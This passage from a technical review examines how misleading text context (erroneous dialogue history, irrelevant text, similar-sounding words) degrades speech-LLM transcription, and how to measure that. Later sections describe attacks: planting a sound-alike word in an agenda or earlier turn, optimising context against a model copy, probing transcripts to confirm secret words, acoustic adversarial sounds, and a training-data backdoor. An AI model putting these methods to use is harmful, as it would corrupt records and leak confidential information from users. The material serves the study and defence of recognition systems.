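Errors in the history worsened results by 0.38 points in the original recordings and 1.05 points in severe noise. Noise makes the recogniser depend more on the history and also adds errors to it. But history also helped more in noise, so history with errors kept about 80% of the benefit of error-free history in both conditions. This is much better than the audiobook result, though the test speech was close to the training material in subject and style.

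The test was lenient in one respect, because the history also included the assistant's replies. These came from existing written dialogues, so they matched what the user had said even when the recogniser had misheard it. In the invented call to the clinic, the assistant would have answered about Dr Thole every time, putting the correct name back into the history.

### The same recording with five histories

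*Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-ContextASR Bench, a benchmark that controls which words are transcribed wrongly and whether they come up again. Researchers can't control either in tests on ordinary recordings. The benchmark contains 250 Mandarin names and specialist terms. Each term has one recording of a user's question that contains it and five versions of the previous turn, which makes 1,250 test items. Since the recording stays the same, any change in the transcript of the term comes from the history.

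The researchers created realistic errors by changing one character of each target term to another with the same or a similar pronunciation. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, chose the most plausible of up to ten alternatives as the confusable term and wrote the dialogues. Each previous turn contains a user's question and an assistant's written reply. In the versions with an error, the simulated transcript of the earlier question contains the confusable term, and the reply either corrects or repeats it. The irrelevant histories come from dialogues about other terms and contain neither the target term nor its confusable form.

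The table gives the entity recall of two released models, without further training, when the history consisted only of text.

| Previous turn | Earlier transcript | Assistant's reply | Qwen3-Omni (%) | Step-Audio-2-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| Different subject | Term absent | Term absent | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| Same subject | Term absent | Term absent | 74.0 | 63.2 |
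| Correct mention | Right term | Right term | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| Corrected error | Wrong term | Right term | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Repeated error | Wrong term | Wrong term | 67.6 | 52.8 |

A correct mention in the history had the largest effect, raising recall by 21.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 26.0 for Step-Audio-2-mini. Irrelevant history reduced recall by 5.6 and 4.0 points respectively, and a repeated error reduced it by 6.4 and 14.4 points. A developer who removed all history to avoid these losses would also lose the larger gains on terms that the history had right.

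Neither model gained from a history on the same subject that did not mention the term. Step-Audio-2-mini lost exactly as much recall with this history as with one on a different subject, so irrelevance may not have caused the loss, and any earlier text that lacks the term may be enough to disturb this model. Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, lost recall only when the subject was different. The lack of gain from a shared subject agrees with the evidence from Speech LLaMA that most of the benefit of context comes from copying a written word.

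The losses from irrelevant history also amount to fairly few terms. One term counts for 0.4 points, so Qwen3-Omni got 14 fewer terms right and Step-Audio-2-mini 10 fewer. These are net figures, so if many terms changed in both directions, chance could account for a good part of the difference.

The assistant's reply affected recall far more than the earlier transcript did. In both histories with an error, the transcript contained the wrong term, but recall was 28.4 points higher for Qwen3-Omni and 37.2 points higher for Step-Audio-2-mini when the reply used the right term than when it repeated the wrong one. With a correct reply, the wrong transcript did not harm Qwen3-Omni's recall. The models may treat an assistant's words as more reliable than a user's, but the reply is also the last text before the new recording, and its position could explain the effect equally well.

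Some of the loss after a repeated error may be unavoidable, because some of the wrong characters are pronounced the same as the right ones. The recall figures also don't show how often the models copied the confusable term rather than writing something else. The models were prompted to use the dialogue history as context, with no warning that it might be wrong.

The results allow a rough estimate of how errors in one turn affect the next. Suppose each of the 250 terms comes up in two successive turns, Qwen3-Omni has no history for the first, and the assistant repeats whatever term the model wrote. At a recall of 74%, the model misses 65 terms in the first turn. If all terms were equally difficult, in the second turn it would miss about 21 of those 65 again (32.4%) and about 8 of the other 185 (4.4%). The total of 29 is less than half the 65 it would miss without history.

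But some terms are much harder than others. The 65 that the model misses without history may all be among the 81 that it misses after a repeated error. It would then miss all 65 again, so history would not reduce the number of errors and would help only with terms the model could already recognise. Results for each term would show which estimate is closer to the truth, and the benchmark makes these possible because all five histories use the same recording.

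Each benchmark item has only one earlier turn, and the speech is synthetic. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Omni on human speech, using an accurate transcript of another utterance by the same speaker as the text context. The utterances in the first two collections below were recorded in isolation, so the added text was generally unrelated to the current sentence.

| Test speech | Character error rate without text (%) | With text from the same speaker (%) |
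|---|---|---|
| Mandarin with regional accents (KeSpeech) | 6.60 | 6.88 |
| Cantonese (CV-Yue) | 4.59 | 5.10 |
| Meetings with overlapping speakers (AliMeeting) | 29.70 | 31.87 |

The added text increased the error rate in all three tests, although it contained no recognition errors. On the Cantonese recordings, recall of names and specialist terms fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. The prompt for the accent and dialect tests included an instruction to use the vocabulary and topics of the reference transcript. This instruction was unsuitable for unconnected sentences and probably made the results worse. Later fine-tuning on dialogues like those in the benchmark removed most of the losses from irrelevant and erroneous history.

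### Whether irrelevant history suggests particular errors

Irrelevant history could harm performance by making the task harder in general, as a longer prompt would, or by pushing the model towards particular words in that history. Error rates and recall do not distinguish between these explanations. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, using two speech LLMs, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio, which answered questions about a series of recordings. The history was audio and the task was not transcription, but the researchers could choose which wrong answer the history contained.

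In the first test, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio received three recordings of natural speech and a multiple-choice question about one of them. The other two recordings either contained none of the possible answers or supported wrong ones. Recordings that supported wrong answers reduced MOSS-Audio's accuracy from 84.2% to 78.7% and MiMo-Audio's from 48.2% to 39.7%. On questions that both models could answer from the relevant recording alone, accuracy still fell by 2.8 percentage points for MOSS-Audio and 10.1 for MiMo-Audio.

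In a further test, Song and colleagues kept the number of recordings at nine and varied how many supported a particular wrong answer. Each additional supporting recording raised that answer's score relative to the correct answer, by 0.260 for MOSS-Audio and 0.089 for MiMo-Audio. Recordings that supported a different wrong answer changed the score by less than 0.01. The length of the history can't explain the shift, since it was held constant. In one example from their synthetic-speech tests, a person's backpack was orange and her suitcase was purple. MOSS-Audio gave the suitcase's colour correctly from the relevant recording, but answered "orange" when the recording about the backpack was also present.

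Song and colleagues took the internal signals that the model had computed for a question about one event and inserted them while it processed a question about another. The answer then followed the inserted question in at least 98.6% of cases. The model therefore had a usable record of which event the question was about, but information from another event could still affect its answer. If transcription works the same way, telling the model to transcribe only the current recording will not be enough to keep words from the history out of the transcript.

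How the wrong information reached the output depended heavily on the answer format. In 2,048 test conditions without answer options, MOSS-Audio gave the answer from the irrelevant recording 151 times and MiMo-Audio 22 times. These counts fell to 2 and 3 when the researchers prevented the later layers of each network, and the answer tokens at every layer, from attending to that recording. With multiple-choice questions, a similar block in the later layers reduced the errors only from 175 to 124 for MOSS-Audio and from 94 to 49 for MiMo-Audio, because the earlier layers had already carried the information into the representations of the question and its options.

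A transcript is more like the free-form answers, because a recogniser writes it token by token without a list of options. Errors copied from irrelevant history may therefore depend on the model still having access to that history as it writes. However, the researchers already knew that the recording they blocked was irrelevant, whereas a deployed recogniser would first have to identify which recording to block.

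## Similar-sounding and deliberately planted words

Most words in an irrelevant text sound nothing like what the speaker is saying, so the audio rules them out. A confusable term is a wrong word or name that sounds like the right one, so the audio supports it almost as well. Suppose someone in a meeting says "Texas", and the text context favours another word by 50 to 1 (all odds here are invented). If the other word is "giraffe", the audio might favour "Texas" by a million to 1, and "Texas" still wins by 20,000 to 1. If the other word is "Nexus", the name of a project, the audio might favour "Texas" by only 20 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 2 for "Nexus", which gives the wrong word a probability of 0.71.

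One well-chosen word can do more harm than pages of random text. Similar-sounding words often enter the context by accident, for instance when a company directory contains both "Thole" and "Toll". Someone who can guess what the speaker will say may also plant one on purpose. Tests with random word lists measure the average effect of accidents, not the effect of a planted word, which is closer to the worst case.

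### Distractors in a long biasing list

A longer biasing list is more likely to contain a confusable term. If each random entry had a 0.2% chance of sounding like a given name, a list of 10 entries would contain such an entry about 2% of the time, and a list of 250 about 39% of the time.

*How to Recognize New Words* measured how recognition of real speech changes as the list grows, using test data that included 47.8 hours of YouTube recordings. Each list contained the rare words the speaker said, plus up to 250 distractors chosen at random from the other rare words in the test set. The table gives the error rate on rare words in the YouTube recordings for three speech LLMs and a version of Whisper with a dynamic vocabulary. The dynamic vocabulary is an added component that turns each list entry into a possible output token.

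| Biasing list | Qwen3-ASR (%) | Qwen3-Omni (%) | VibeVoice-ASR (%) | Whisper, dynamic vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.80 | 51.57 | 60.19 | 48.07 |
| Spoken words only | 24.52 | 5.08 | 4.17 | 5.73 |
| Spoken words and 10 distractors | 20.78 | 9.58 | 11.66 | 5.75 |
| Spoken words and 100 distractors | 41.27 | 20.86 | 21.37 | 6.18 |
| Spoken words and 250 distractors | 48.32 | 26.98 | 27.92 | 6.69 |
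| 250 distractors only | 57.79 | 48.88 | 59.46 | 52.03 |

With 250 distractors, Qwen3-ASR kept only about a quarter of the list's benefit, and the other two speech LLMs kept a little over half. But none of the three did worse than with no list, and a list containing only distractors changed their results little. Their error rates on all other words rose by at most 1 point. Random distractors seem mainly to have stopped these models from finding the right entry, and only seldom to have made them write a wrong one, but the study gives no count of false insertions for the speech LLMs to confirm this.

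The ordinary speech LLM that Deng and colleagues tested did much worse, making more than twice as many errors with a 500-word list as with none. The three models in the table were trained to use context, which probably explains part of the difference. They were also given shorter lists.

The evidence on false insertions comes from the Whisper version with a dynamic vocabulary. Each list entry has its own token, so one wrong token inserts the whole entry. On recordings of company earnings calls, a list of 250 distractors containing none of the spoken rare words raised the method's error rate on those words from 18.73% to 28.98%. Most of the errors that distractors added to this method were insertions. A second Whisper-based method first decides whether any entry is relevant and then uses only the best match. Its error rate rose only to 21.99% in the same test, perhaps because it can reject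 every entry.

Training on long lists also seems to help. In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues*, Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite-Speech with lists of 1 to 200 words. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, the model's error rate on listed words was 4.2% with 10 entries and 5.8% with 200, compared with 20.5% for a version that used no list. Errors on other words hardly changed.

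Results from the same study hint that similarity matters as well as length. Novitasari and colleagues paired each entry with common words as a guide to its pronunciation, such as "healthy" for "Shelley", which has the same vowels. With 10 entries, the error rate was 3.2% whether the guides were chosen for their vowels or mainly for their spelling. With 200 entries, it was 5.3% for the vowel-based guides and 4.4% for the spelling-based ones, a gap that length alone cannot explain because the lists were equally long. The researchers suggest that the model made errors because some distractors had vowel guides much like those of the spoken words. This is indirect evidence about confusable terms, since the guides were alike but the entries themselves were not necessarily so.

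The order of words in a list also affects recognition, even when it carries no information about which entry is likelier. *How to Recognize New Words* reports, without figures, that speech LLMs do better on a word near the beginning of the prompt. Every list was sorted alphabetically to make the comparison fair, so a name's initial letter may have affected how well the models recognised it. An application that appends new names to the end of its list may give those names the least help, although they need it most. A confusable term at the top of a list also seems likely to do more harm than one further down, but nobody has shown this.

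### Words that leak from the context

Besides causing a transcription error, a confusable term can leak confidential information. A meeting assistant may receive a confidential project brief to help it spell names and later write a summary, and its transcript may then go to people not meant to see the brief. If somebody says "Texas" and the assistant writes "Nexus", those readers learn a word that appeared only in the brief. Züfle and Niehues (2026), in *When Helpful Context Leaks*, describe this kind of leak, which requires no attacker, as an overlooked privacy risk.

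Their test uses real English recordings of read sentences, European Parliament speeches and conference talks. They extracted the names of people, organisations, places, products and events from the transcripts, then searched a pronouncing dictionary for a word that differs from each name by one or two phonemes. This produced 679 pairs, of which 604 differ by only one phoneme and almost three quarters come from the parliamentary speeches. Both words in a pair had to begin with the same sound, which would exclude the researchers' example of "Texas" and "Nexus".

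The context was synthetic. For each pair, the language model Gemma 3 received the transcript and wrote a sentence on the same topic and in the same style, using the similar-sounding word in place of the spoken name. The recogniser then received the wrong word alone, this sentence, or a passage of five or ten sentences that included it.

Züfle and Niehues tested two speech LLMs, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-multimodal-instruct. As released, both made more errors on ordinary words when given a context. They therefore fine-tuned LoRA adapters for each model on 1,128 recordings with text that contained the name the speaker actually said, and called the result the prompt-adapted model. To imitate a company that trains a recogniser on its own recordings, they also trained versions on synthetic speech containing the wrong words from the pairs.

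The leakage rate is the share of places in which the model writes the context word instead of the spoken one:

leakage rate = (places where the transcript has the context word) / (places where the speaker says the target word).

Acoustic accuracy has the same denominator as the leakage rate, but counts the places where the transcript has the right word. If speakers say "Texas" 200 times and the model writes "Texas" 170 times, "Nexus" 20 times and something else 10 times, the accuracy is 85% and the leakage rate is 10%. The leakage rate does not count a context word that the model writes elsewhere in the sentence, although that would reveal the word just as well.

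The paper plots its leakage rates instead of tabulating them, but the direction of the effects is clear:

| Customisation | Text context at test time | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adaptation | None | None |
| Prompt adaptation | Wrong word alone | Present |
| Prompt adaptation | Sentence with the wrong word | Higher |
| Prompt adaptation | Five or ten sentences | About as high as with one sentence |
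| Prompt adaptation and training on the wrong words | Text with the wrong word | Much higher |
| Training on domain speech | None | Close to zero |

The last row qualifies the claim in the paper's abstract that both prompting and fine-tuning cause measurable leakage. In the detailed results, the risk appears only when the prompt contains a similar-sounding word, and fine-tuning then makes it worse.

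Accuracy on the target names was already high without any context and rose further when the context contained the right name. A single word or sentence of context provided most of the gain. Training on speech that contained the name also raised accuracy, even without a prompt. The prompt-adapted models' error rate on the surrounding words stayed at about 9% regardless of context length, so leakage was not part of a general decline in recognition.

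The prompt-adapted models leaked more than the released ones, as expected, because the text in their training always contained the right name. The finding does not necessarily apply to all context training, since a developer could include misleading examples.

It is harder to say how often this would happen in a real meeting. In 186 of the 679 tests, the context sentence was nearly identical to the spoken one, apart from the wrong word. Leakage was highest in these cases and lowest in the 333 where the two sentences differed most. A project brief rarely contains a speaker's next sentence almost word for word, so the less similar cases are a better guide to accidental leakage. The near-copies are more like a rough draft given to a second recogniser. Word pairs one phoneme apart leaked slightly more than pairs two apart, but only 75 pairs were two apart. The rate in practice also depends on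 how often a confidential term has a sound-alike that people say, which the study did not estimate.

Züfle and Niehues tested whether including the spoken word in the prompt alongside the wrong one would reduce leakage. When the context supports both words equally, the model has to use the audio to choose between them. Leakage fell sharply in the prompt-adapted models and by less in those that had also been trained on the wrong words. Accuracy was slightly lower than when the prompt contained only the right word. Lakomkin and colleagues had similarly found that Speech LLaMA kept most of the benefit of real context when a similar-sounding word appeared alongside the right one.

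A developer does not know in advance which word the speaker will say. The developer could look up sound-alikes for each confidential term and add them all to the prompt, but this would make the prompt longer, and the researchers did not test it. They found the best balance between accuracy and leakage in models fine-tuned on domain speech and used without a context prompt. Those models need retraining for new terms, and many applications need the brief for other tasks. An assistant could still transcribe the meeting without the brief and read it only when writing the summary, but it would misspell more names.

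A participant could also exploit leakage deliberately, by saying words that sound like a suspected secret and then reading the transcript. As an invented example, suppose that a recogniser transcribes "Texas" as "Nexus" 5% of the time when "Nexus" is in its context and 0.1% of the time when it is not. A single "Nexus" in the transcript then multiplies the odds that the word is in the context by 50, which raises a probability of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3. A second occurrence would make it close to certain if the errors were independent. Because the participant needs a rough idea of how the secret word sounds, this method is better for confirming a guess than for discovering a completely unknown word.

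Some leakage may not need a similar-sounding word. In *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the model often writes all or part of the last sentence of its prompt when the microphone picks up breathing, or background noise during a long pause. Another user, in the forum thread *GPT-4o-Transcribe*, reports that the related larger model reproduces the prompt exactly, and does so every time with some prompts. These are customers' reports, not controlled tests or statements by OpenAI, but they fit the odds formula. When nobody is speaking, the audio provides little evidence for one sentence over another, so the context can easily determine the output.

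### What someone needs in order to plant a word

To plant a word, a person must be able to edit text that the recogniser will read, such as a shared agenda, a contact list, a video title or an earlier turn of the conversation. They must also know roughly which word the speaker will say and find another that sounds like it. They do not need to alter the recording, know the model's weights or be present when the speaker talks. Suppose a team is about to order from Halden Freight, and a dishonest competitor, Holden Freight, can edit the agenda (both firms are invented). If the competitor adds its own name in a few plausible sentences, the minutes may record an order from the wrong company.

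Someone who plants a word cannot be certain of the result, which depends on how clearly people speak and what else is in the context. The word also stays in the document in plain text, where somebody may notice it, although a real company name on an agenda hardly looks suspicious. Planting the word in an earlier turn of a conversation gives the attacker a further advantage, because an assistant may repeat it in its reply. That case was the most damaging in the dialogue tests by Li and colleagues.

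Other attacks alter the audio instead of the text. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that altering a recording could make the recogniser DeepSpeech produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can change the audio but not the text prompt, the reverse of someone who plants a word. The attacker uses the model's weights to compute a short, fixed sound and plays it before any recording. A 3.2-second sound made Qwen2-Audio return an empty transcript for every utterance when the model chose the most probable token at each step. Granite-Speech returned an empty transcript 98.5% of the time under the same method, but only 46.0% of the time when it kept several candidate transcripts and compared them.

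*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also interfere with live speech. The attacker's system takes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy. On audiobook recordings, the strongest configuration raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that is not a speech LLM and receives no text context, from about 2% to 35.6%.

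| Method | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Planted word | Text that the recogniser reads | Roughly which word the speaker will say |
| Fixed sound before the speech | The audio input | The model's weights, in order to compute the sound |
| Interference with live speech | Sound that reaches the microphone | The opening of the speech, and a recogniser on which to train the noise generator |

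Xie and colleagues classify audio attacks by whether the attacker can hear all of the utterance, only its opening, or none of it. Someone who plants a word in a meeting agenda hears none of it, but may be able to predict the one name that matters from the meeting's topic. An attacker with access to the training data could act even earlier, by creating a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in the model. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor created by altering one word in each affected training example, which remained effective when only 1% of examples were affected. Such a backdoor becomes part of the model, so it can't be removed by editing the context, as a planted word can.

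Some models fail badly even when the context is genuine and on topic, so an attacker would hardly need to choose the words. Poncelet and Van hamme (2026), in *Towards Deep Contextual Reasoning from Broad Descriptions for ASR with Speech-LLM*, gave several speech LLMs the cleaned-up titles, descriptions and tags of the videos they were transcribing. On nine hours of academic talks, this text raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 13.1% to 257.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 12.8% to 28.8%. After fine-tuning on a filtered set of similar material, Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 9.8% with context, compared with 10.2% for a version fine-tuned without it. A reader would immediately notice a transcript full of invented text, but could much more easily miss a single wrong company name, which barely changes the WER.

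A brief literature search found no study that optimises text context to mislead a recogniser, as researchers do with sounds. The "attacks" in the literature are mostly random or hand-designed mismatches. The abstract of *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, as reproduced on the third-party website OpenTrain, contains the term "irrelevant-context attacks", but those tests used a random sample of text from the TED data. The pairs that Züfle and Niehues built come closer to a real attack because each contains a word chosen for its sound, but they took the words from a dictionary by a fixed rule and did not revise the text in response to the model's output.

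An attacker with a copy of the model could do exactly that. If w is the wrong word, the aim would be to find the context C that maximises the average of

p(w | X, C)

over many recordings X of the expected sentence, which a speech synthesiser could supply. The attacker could try different words, surrounding sentences and positions in the prompt, and keep whichever combination worked best. Published tests with random text therefore probably understate what a determined writer could achieve, but nobody has measured by how much.

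## Measuring robustness to misleading context

The degradation gap is the error rate with misleading context minus the error rate with a stated reference context:

gap = WER(misleading) − WER(reference).

The meaning of the gap depends on whether the reference is an empty context, predicted history or oracle history. If the reference is an empty context, a positive gap means that the recogniser would have done better with no text. If it is predicted history, the gap measures the effect of replacing a deployed recogniser's usual history with misleading text. If it is oracle history, the gap measures the distance from a best case that no deployed system reaches.

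Two models from *From Oracle to Noisy Context* show how much the choice matters. Guo and colleagues trained both on correct transcripts of earlier utterances. One model received two earlier utterances and was trained with context dropout, which randomly deleted the history in about half of the examples. The other received five and had no dropout. The table compares their results on TED talks when random text replaced the history.

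| | Two utterances, with dropout | Five utterances, no dropout |
|---|---|---|
| WER with random history (%) | 9.23 | 11.83 |
| Gap from no history (points) | +1.34 | +3.94 |
| Gap from correct history (points) | +3.57 | +3.11 |
| Gap from predicted history (points) | +3.64 | +1.49 |

Compared with no history, the five-utterance model suffers about three times as much from random text. Compared with predicted history, which is the reference that Guo and colleagues use, it suffers less than half as much. (They print the two-utterance gap as 3.46, but the difference between their error rates of 9.23% and 5.59% is 3.64.)

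Splitting the gap into two parts explains the reversal:

WER(misleading) − WER(predicted) = [WER(misleading) − WER(empty)] + [WER(empty) − WER(predicted)].

The first bracket is the harm from the misleading text, and the second is the benefit lost by removing the usual history. For the two-utterance model, the gap of 3.64 points consists of 1.34 points of harm and 2.30 points of lost benefit. The five-utterance model did worse with its own history than with none, so its second bracket is negative, at −2.45. A recogniser that makes good use of its history will therefore have a large gap even if misleading text does it no harm.

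### A paired test

A good test runs the same model on the same recordings with an empty context, correct history, predicted history and several kinds of misleading text. The misleading text should include both confusable terms and irrelevant passages, because their effects can differ greatly.

Few benchmarks cover this range. *Think Before You Transcribe* (2026) introduces one for biasing lists, RACE-Bench, which supplies each recording with a list of correct terms, a list from a search program and a list in which every term is wrong. The paper compares three earlier benchmarks and finds no wholly incorrect lists in any of them. MM-ContextASR Bench has nearly the same design for dialogue, pairing each recording with five histories. However, its prompt includes the instruction to use the dialogue history only when there is one, so the instruction changes along with the context. Adding a harmless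 text of the same length, introduced by the same instruction, would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the context.

Because every condition uses the same recordings, the evaluator can subtract errors recording by recording. Let nᵢ be the number of words spoken in recording i, and let eᵢ(M) and eᵢ(R) be the model's errors with the misleading and the reference context. Then

gap = Σᵢ [eᵢ(M) − eᵢ(R)] / Σᵢ nᵢ.

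A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for this gap. The evaluator draws recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw keeps a recording's two error counts together, so its difficulty largely cancels out. With predicted history, an error in one utterance can cause another in the next, so the evaluator should draw whole talks or conversations instead of single utterances.

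Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) show why pairing matters in a study of helpful prompts, *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*. They ran two commercial recognisers on 19 cassette sides (about 10.6 hours) of oral-history interviews from Alaska. Each recogniser transcribed each side with no prompt, with a general template, and with a full prompt that gave names, a biography and local vocabulary. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their analysis code before scoring the full set of results.

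The study detected no effect of the full prompt on gpt-4o-transcribe's overall accuracy. WER rose on 12 of the 19 sides, and the median change per side was an increase of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−1.1 to +1.0). The median WER was still lower with the full prompt (32.7%) than without a prompt (35.1%).

Even this interval leaves out variation between runs. When Cochran and colleagues ran the recognisers again, the results differed more between runs than they had between prompts. A test of a commercial service therefore needs several transcriptions of each recording in each condition.

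A few runaway outputs can also dominate an average. With the full prompt, the other recogniser, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a median change in WER of −0.4 points, but its WER over all words fell by 9.5 points. Most of that fall came from sides on which it had broken down without a prompt, including one where the WER went from 410% to 140%. Cochran and colleagues inspected all 12 outputs with a WER above 100% and found that eight, all from Gemini, repeated a single passage between 46 and 3,924 times. Evaluators should report the number of such outputs separately, because one collapse and many small errors can produce the same average.

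### Listed words, unlisted words and entity recall

A biasing list is meant to change a few words, so its effect may barely show in the overall WER. *How to Recognize New Words* therefore reports separate error rates for words on the list and for all others. If s is the share of spoken words that are on the list, then, leaving insertions aside,

WER = s × WER(listed) + (1 − s) × WER(unlisted).

In the oral-history recordings, only 4.6% of words were listed (s = 0.046). The full prompt reduced gpt-4o-transcribe's error rate on listed words from 23.7% to 22.0%, which lowers the overall WER by 0.046 × 1.7, or about 0.08 percentage points. Its error rate on unlisted words barely changed, from 34.9% to 35.1%. Gemini's error rate rose on both groups, and on unlisted words it went from 36.3% to 41.0%. Scoring only the listed words would miss this damage to the rest of the transcript.

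Neither of these rates measures false insertions, because both count only words that somebody said. Cochran and colleagues separately counted how often a listed term appeared more times in the transcript than in the speech. For gpt-4o-transcribe, the full prompt raised the number of surplus terms from 18 to 48, even though it made the transcription of listed words more accurate.

Precision, the share of listed terms in the transcript that the speaker said, also falls when a recogniser inserts terms that were not spoken. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026), a benchmark of clips from company earnings calls, found that some systems inserted plausible names from the list that were not in the audio. It recommends reporting scores for the listed terms together with WER. For a planted word, the leakage rate is a more direct measure because it shows how often that word replaces the spoken one.

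A model can have high entity recall and still fail seriously. *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 40,000 synthetic recordings in English and Mandarin, containing over 300,000 names and specialist terms. Audio-language models transcribed the recordings without context, with a broad hint such as the subject area or a film title, and with a list of the terms spoken. Conventional recognisers transcribed them only without context. The table gives results for the English single-speaker recordings. The share of terms missed is 100% minus entity recall.

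| Model | Terms missed, no context (%) | Terms missed, with list (%) | WER, no context (%) | WER, with list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 30.15 | 6.53 | 10.65 | 8.16 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.53 | 8.01 | 4.09 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 21.33 | 8.72 | 5.60 | 3.96 |

With the list, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 missed the fewest terms of the three models, but its WER was more than twice that of either of the others. It hallucinated severely, repeating terms from the prompt instead of transcribing the speech.

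ContextASR-Bench measures how much a recogniser gains from good context. None of its three settings includes wrong context, and its lists contain only terms that the speaker says, so a degradation gap cannot be calculated from its results.

### A broken reference

Some of the gaps that Guo and colleagues report are negative, as if irrelevant text had improved recognition. The most extreme gap, −124.83 points, came from a model trained without dropout, with Whisper's transcripts of the five previous utterances as history. On TED talks, this model had a WER of 135.57% with its own transcripts as history and 10.74% with random text.

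Random text lowered this recogniser's WER from 135.57% to 10.74%, which was still 2.85 points higher than the 7.89% of the baseline without history. The drop was so large because the recogniser had failed in the reference condition. Insertions must account for at least 35.57 points of the WER there, since substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100% of the reference words. A plausible explanation is that the model wrote a long repetition, which then became the history for the next utterance and set off another. Random text would have broken that chain. It also lowered the WER of the same kind of model with four earlier utterances, from 87.37% to 8.80%.

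A WER above 100% is an obvious warning, but milder failures are easy to overlook. A model trained with dropout on three correct earlier utterances had a WER of 12.62% with predicted history and 10.19% with random text. In a table that lists only gaps, its gap of −2.43 points could be mistaken for exceptional robustness, although both error rates are worse than the baseline's. An evaluator should first check that the reference context gives a lower WER than an empty one, and should report both error rates with the gap.

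A negative gap can also be real. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on about two hours of Dutch schoolchildren reading a story aloud. The researchers inserted artificial reading mistakes, such as false starts, into their prompts. A rate of 100% means one inserted mistake per word.

| Prompt | WER, Whisper large-v2 (%) | WER, Whisper large-v3 (%) |
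|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| The story being read, 10% mistakes | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| The story being read, 100% mistakes | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Unrelated sentences, 300% mistakes | 8.1 | 8.9 |

The unrelated prompt gave the best result with both versions. Whisper tends to leave out repetitions and false starts, but the correct transcripts in this test include the children's. The errors in the unrelated prompt suited this style of transcript and apparently led Whisper to write more of these down. Whisper also left out fewer short words with this prompt. When the prompt was the story itself, Whisper sometimes copied its artificial mistakes, which may be why the relevant text made the results worse.

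Gao and colleagues did not test unrelated sentences without mistakes, or the story with 300% mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the text being unrelated. They also replaced any transcript that was more than 20% longer or 5% shorter than the story with Whisper's unprompted transcript. The error rates therefore describe Whisper with this safeguard, and the prompts may have caused more errors without it. Whisper large-v3 triggered the safeguard far more often, which helps explain why its results vary so little.

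### Models with unequal training

The best-known result in *From Oracle to Noisy Context* comes from a model with several defences. Guo and colleagues trained it on imperfect history with dropout, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to teach it to prefer the correct transcript to its own mistaken one. Given two irrelevant earlier utterances as history, this model had a WER of 5.63%, compared with 7.89% for the baseline without history. The comparison seems to imply that irrelevant text is better than no text.

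The defended model has two LoRA adapters from later stages of training, but the paper does not state whether the baseline has any. If it has none, the 2.26-point difference between the models combines the effects of the history and the adapters.

Another result suggests that the extra training explains much of the difference. With one earlier utterance, the defended model had a WER of 5.32% with its own history and 5.23% with random text. A random sentence from another part of the test set contains little information about the current talk, so the content of the history can explain little of the drop from 7.89% to 5.23%. Testing the defended model with an empty prompt would show how much the extra training contributes, and dropout has already trained the model to work without history, but Guo and colleagues do not report that test.

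Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on dialogue history by fine-tuning a separate version of each model without context. For Qwen3-Omni, this raised entity recall from 74.0% to 76.8%. The version fine-tuned with text history had a recall of 76.4% when the history was irrelevant. That is 2.4 points higher than the released model without history, but 0.4 points, or one term out of 250, lower than the model fine-tuned without history.

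Fine-tuning can make the baseline worse. In the same researchers' test on Cantonese, it raised the character error rate without context from 4.59% to 4.89%. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for unequal training by assuming that more training lowers the error rate.

Comparing a recogniser that uses context with a separately trained baseline shows whether a developer should build it at all, while comparing it with the same model given an empty prompt shows whether a particular context helps or harms it once built. For Speech LLaMA, the two baselines differed by 0.28 points, which is more than the harm from random words.

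The same evaluation can involve both unequal training and oracle history, meaning correct transcripts of earlier speech. In *Seewo's Submission to MLC-SLM*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2025) added the previous two utterances to the prompt of a recogniser for conversations in 11 languages, which reduced its combined word and character error rate from 15.48% to 14.30%. They took those utterances from correct human transcripts in both training and testing, and they call the result an upper bound on the benefit of context. They used correct transcripts because their software was too slow to process many conversations one utterance at a time.

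The Seewo model with context was also trained for 2,000 more steps than the model without it, so some of the 1.18-point improvement may have come from the extra training. Even if all of it came from the history, the result would show only that the model can use correct text, because the test included neither predicted nor irrelevant history.

### Indifference that looks like robustness

A recogniser that ignores its prompt has a degradation gap of zero, whichever reference is used. Whisper-small comes close to this in ProfASR-Bench. Piskala found that prompting it with either the correct transcript or text about the wrong subject changed its overall WER by at most 0.06 points. The effects on medical speech were larger but still small. The correct transcript lowered the WER by 0.18 points, and a prompt about an unrelated subject lowered it by 0.12.

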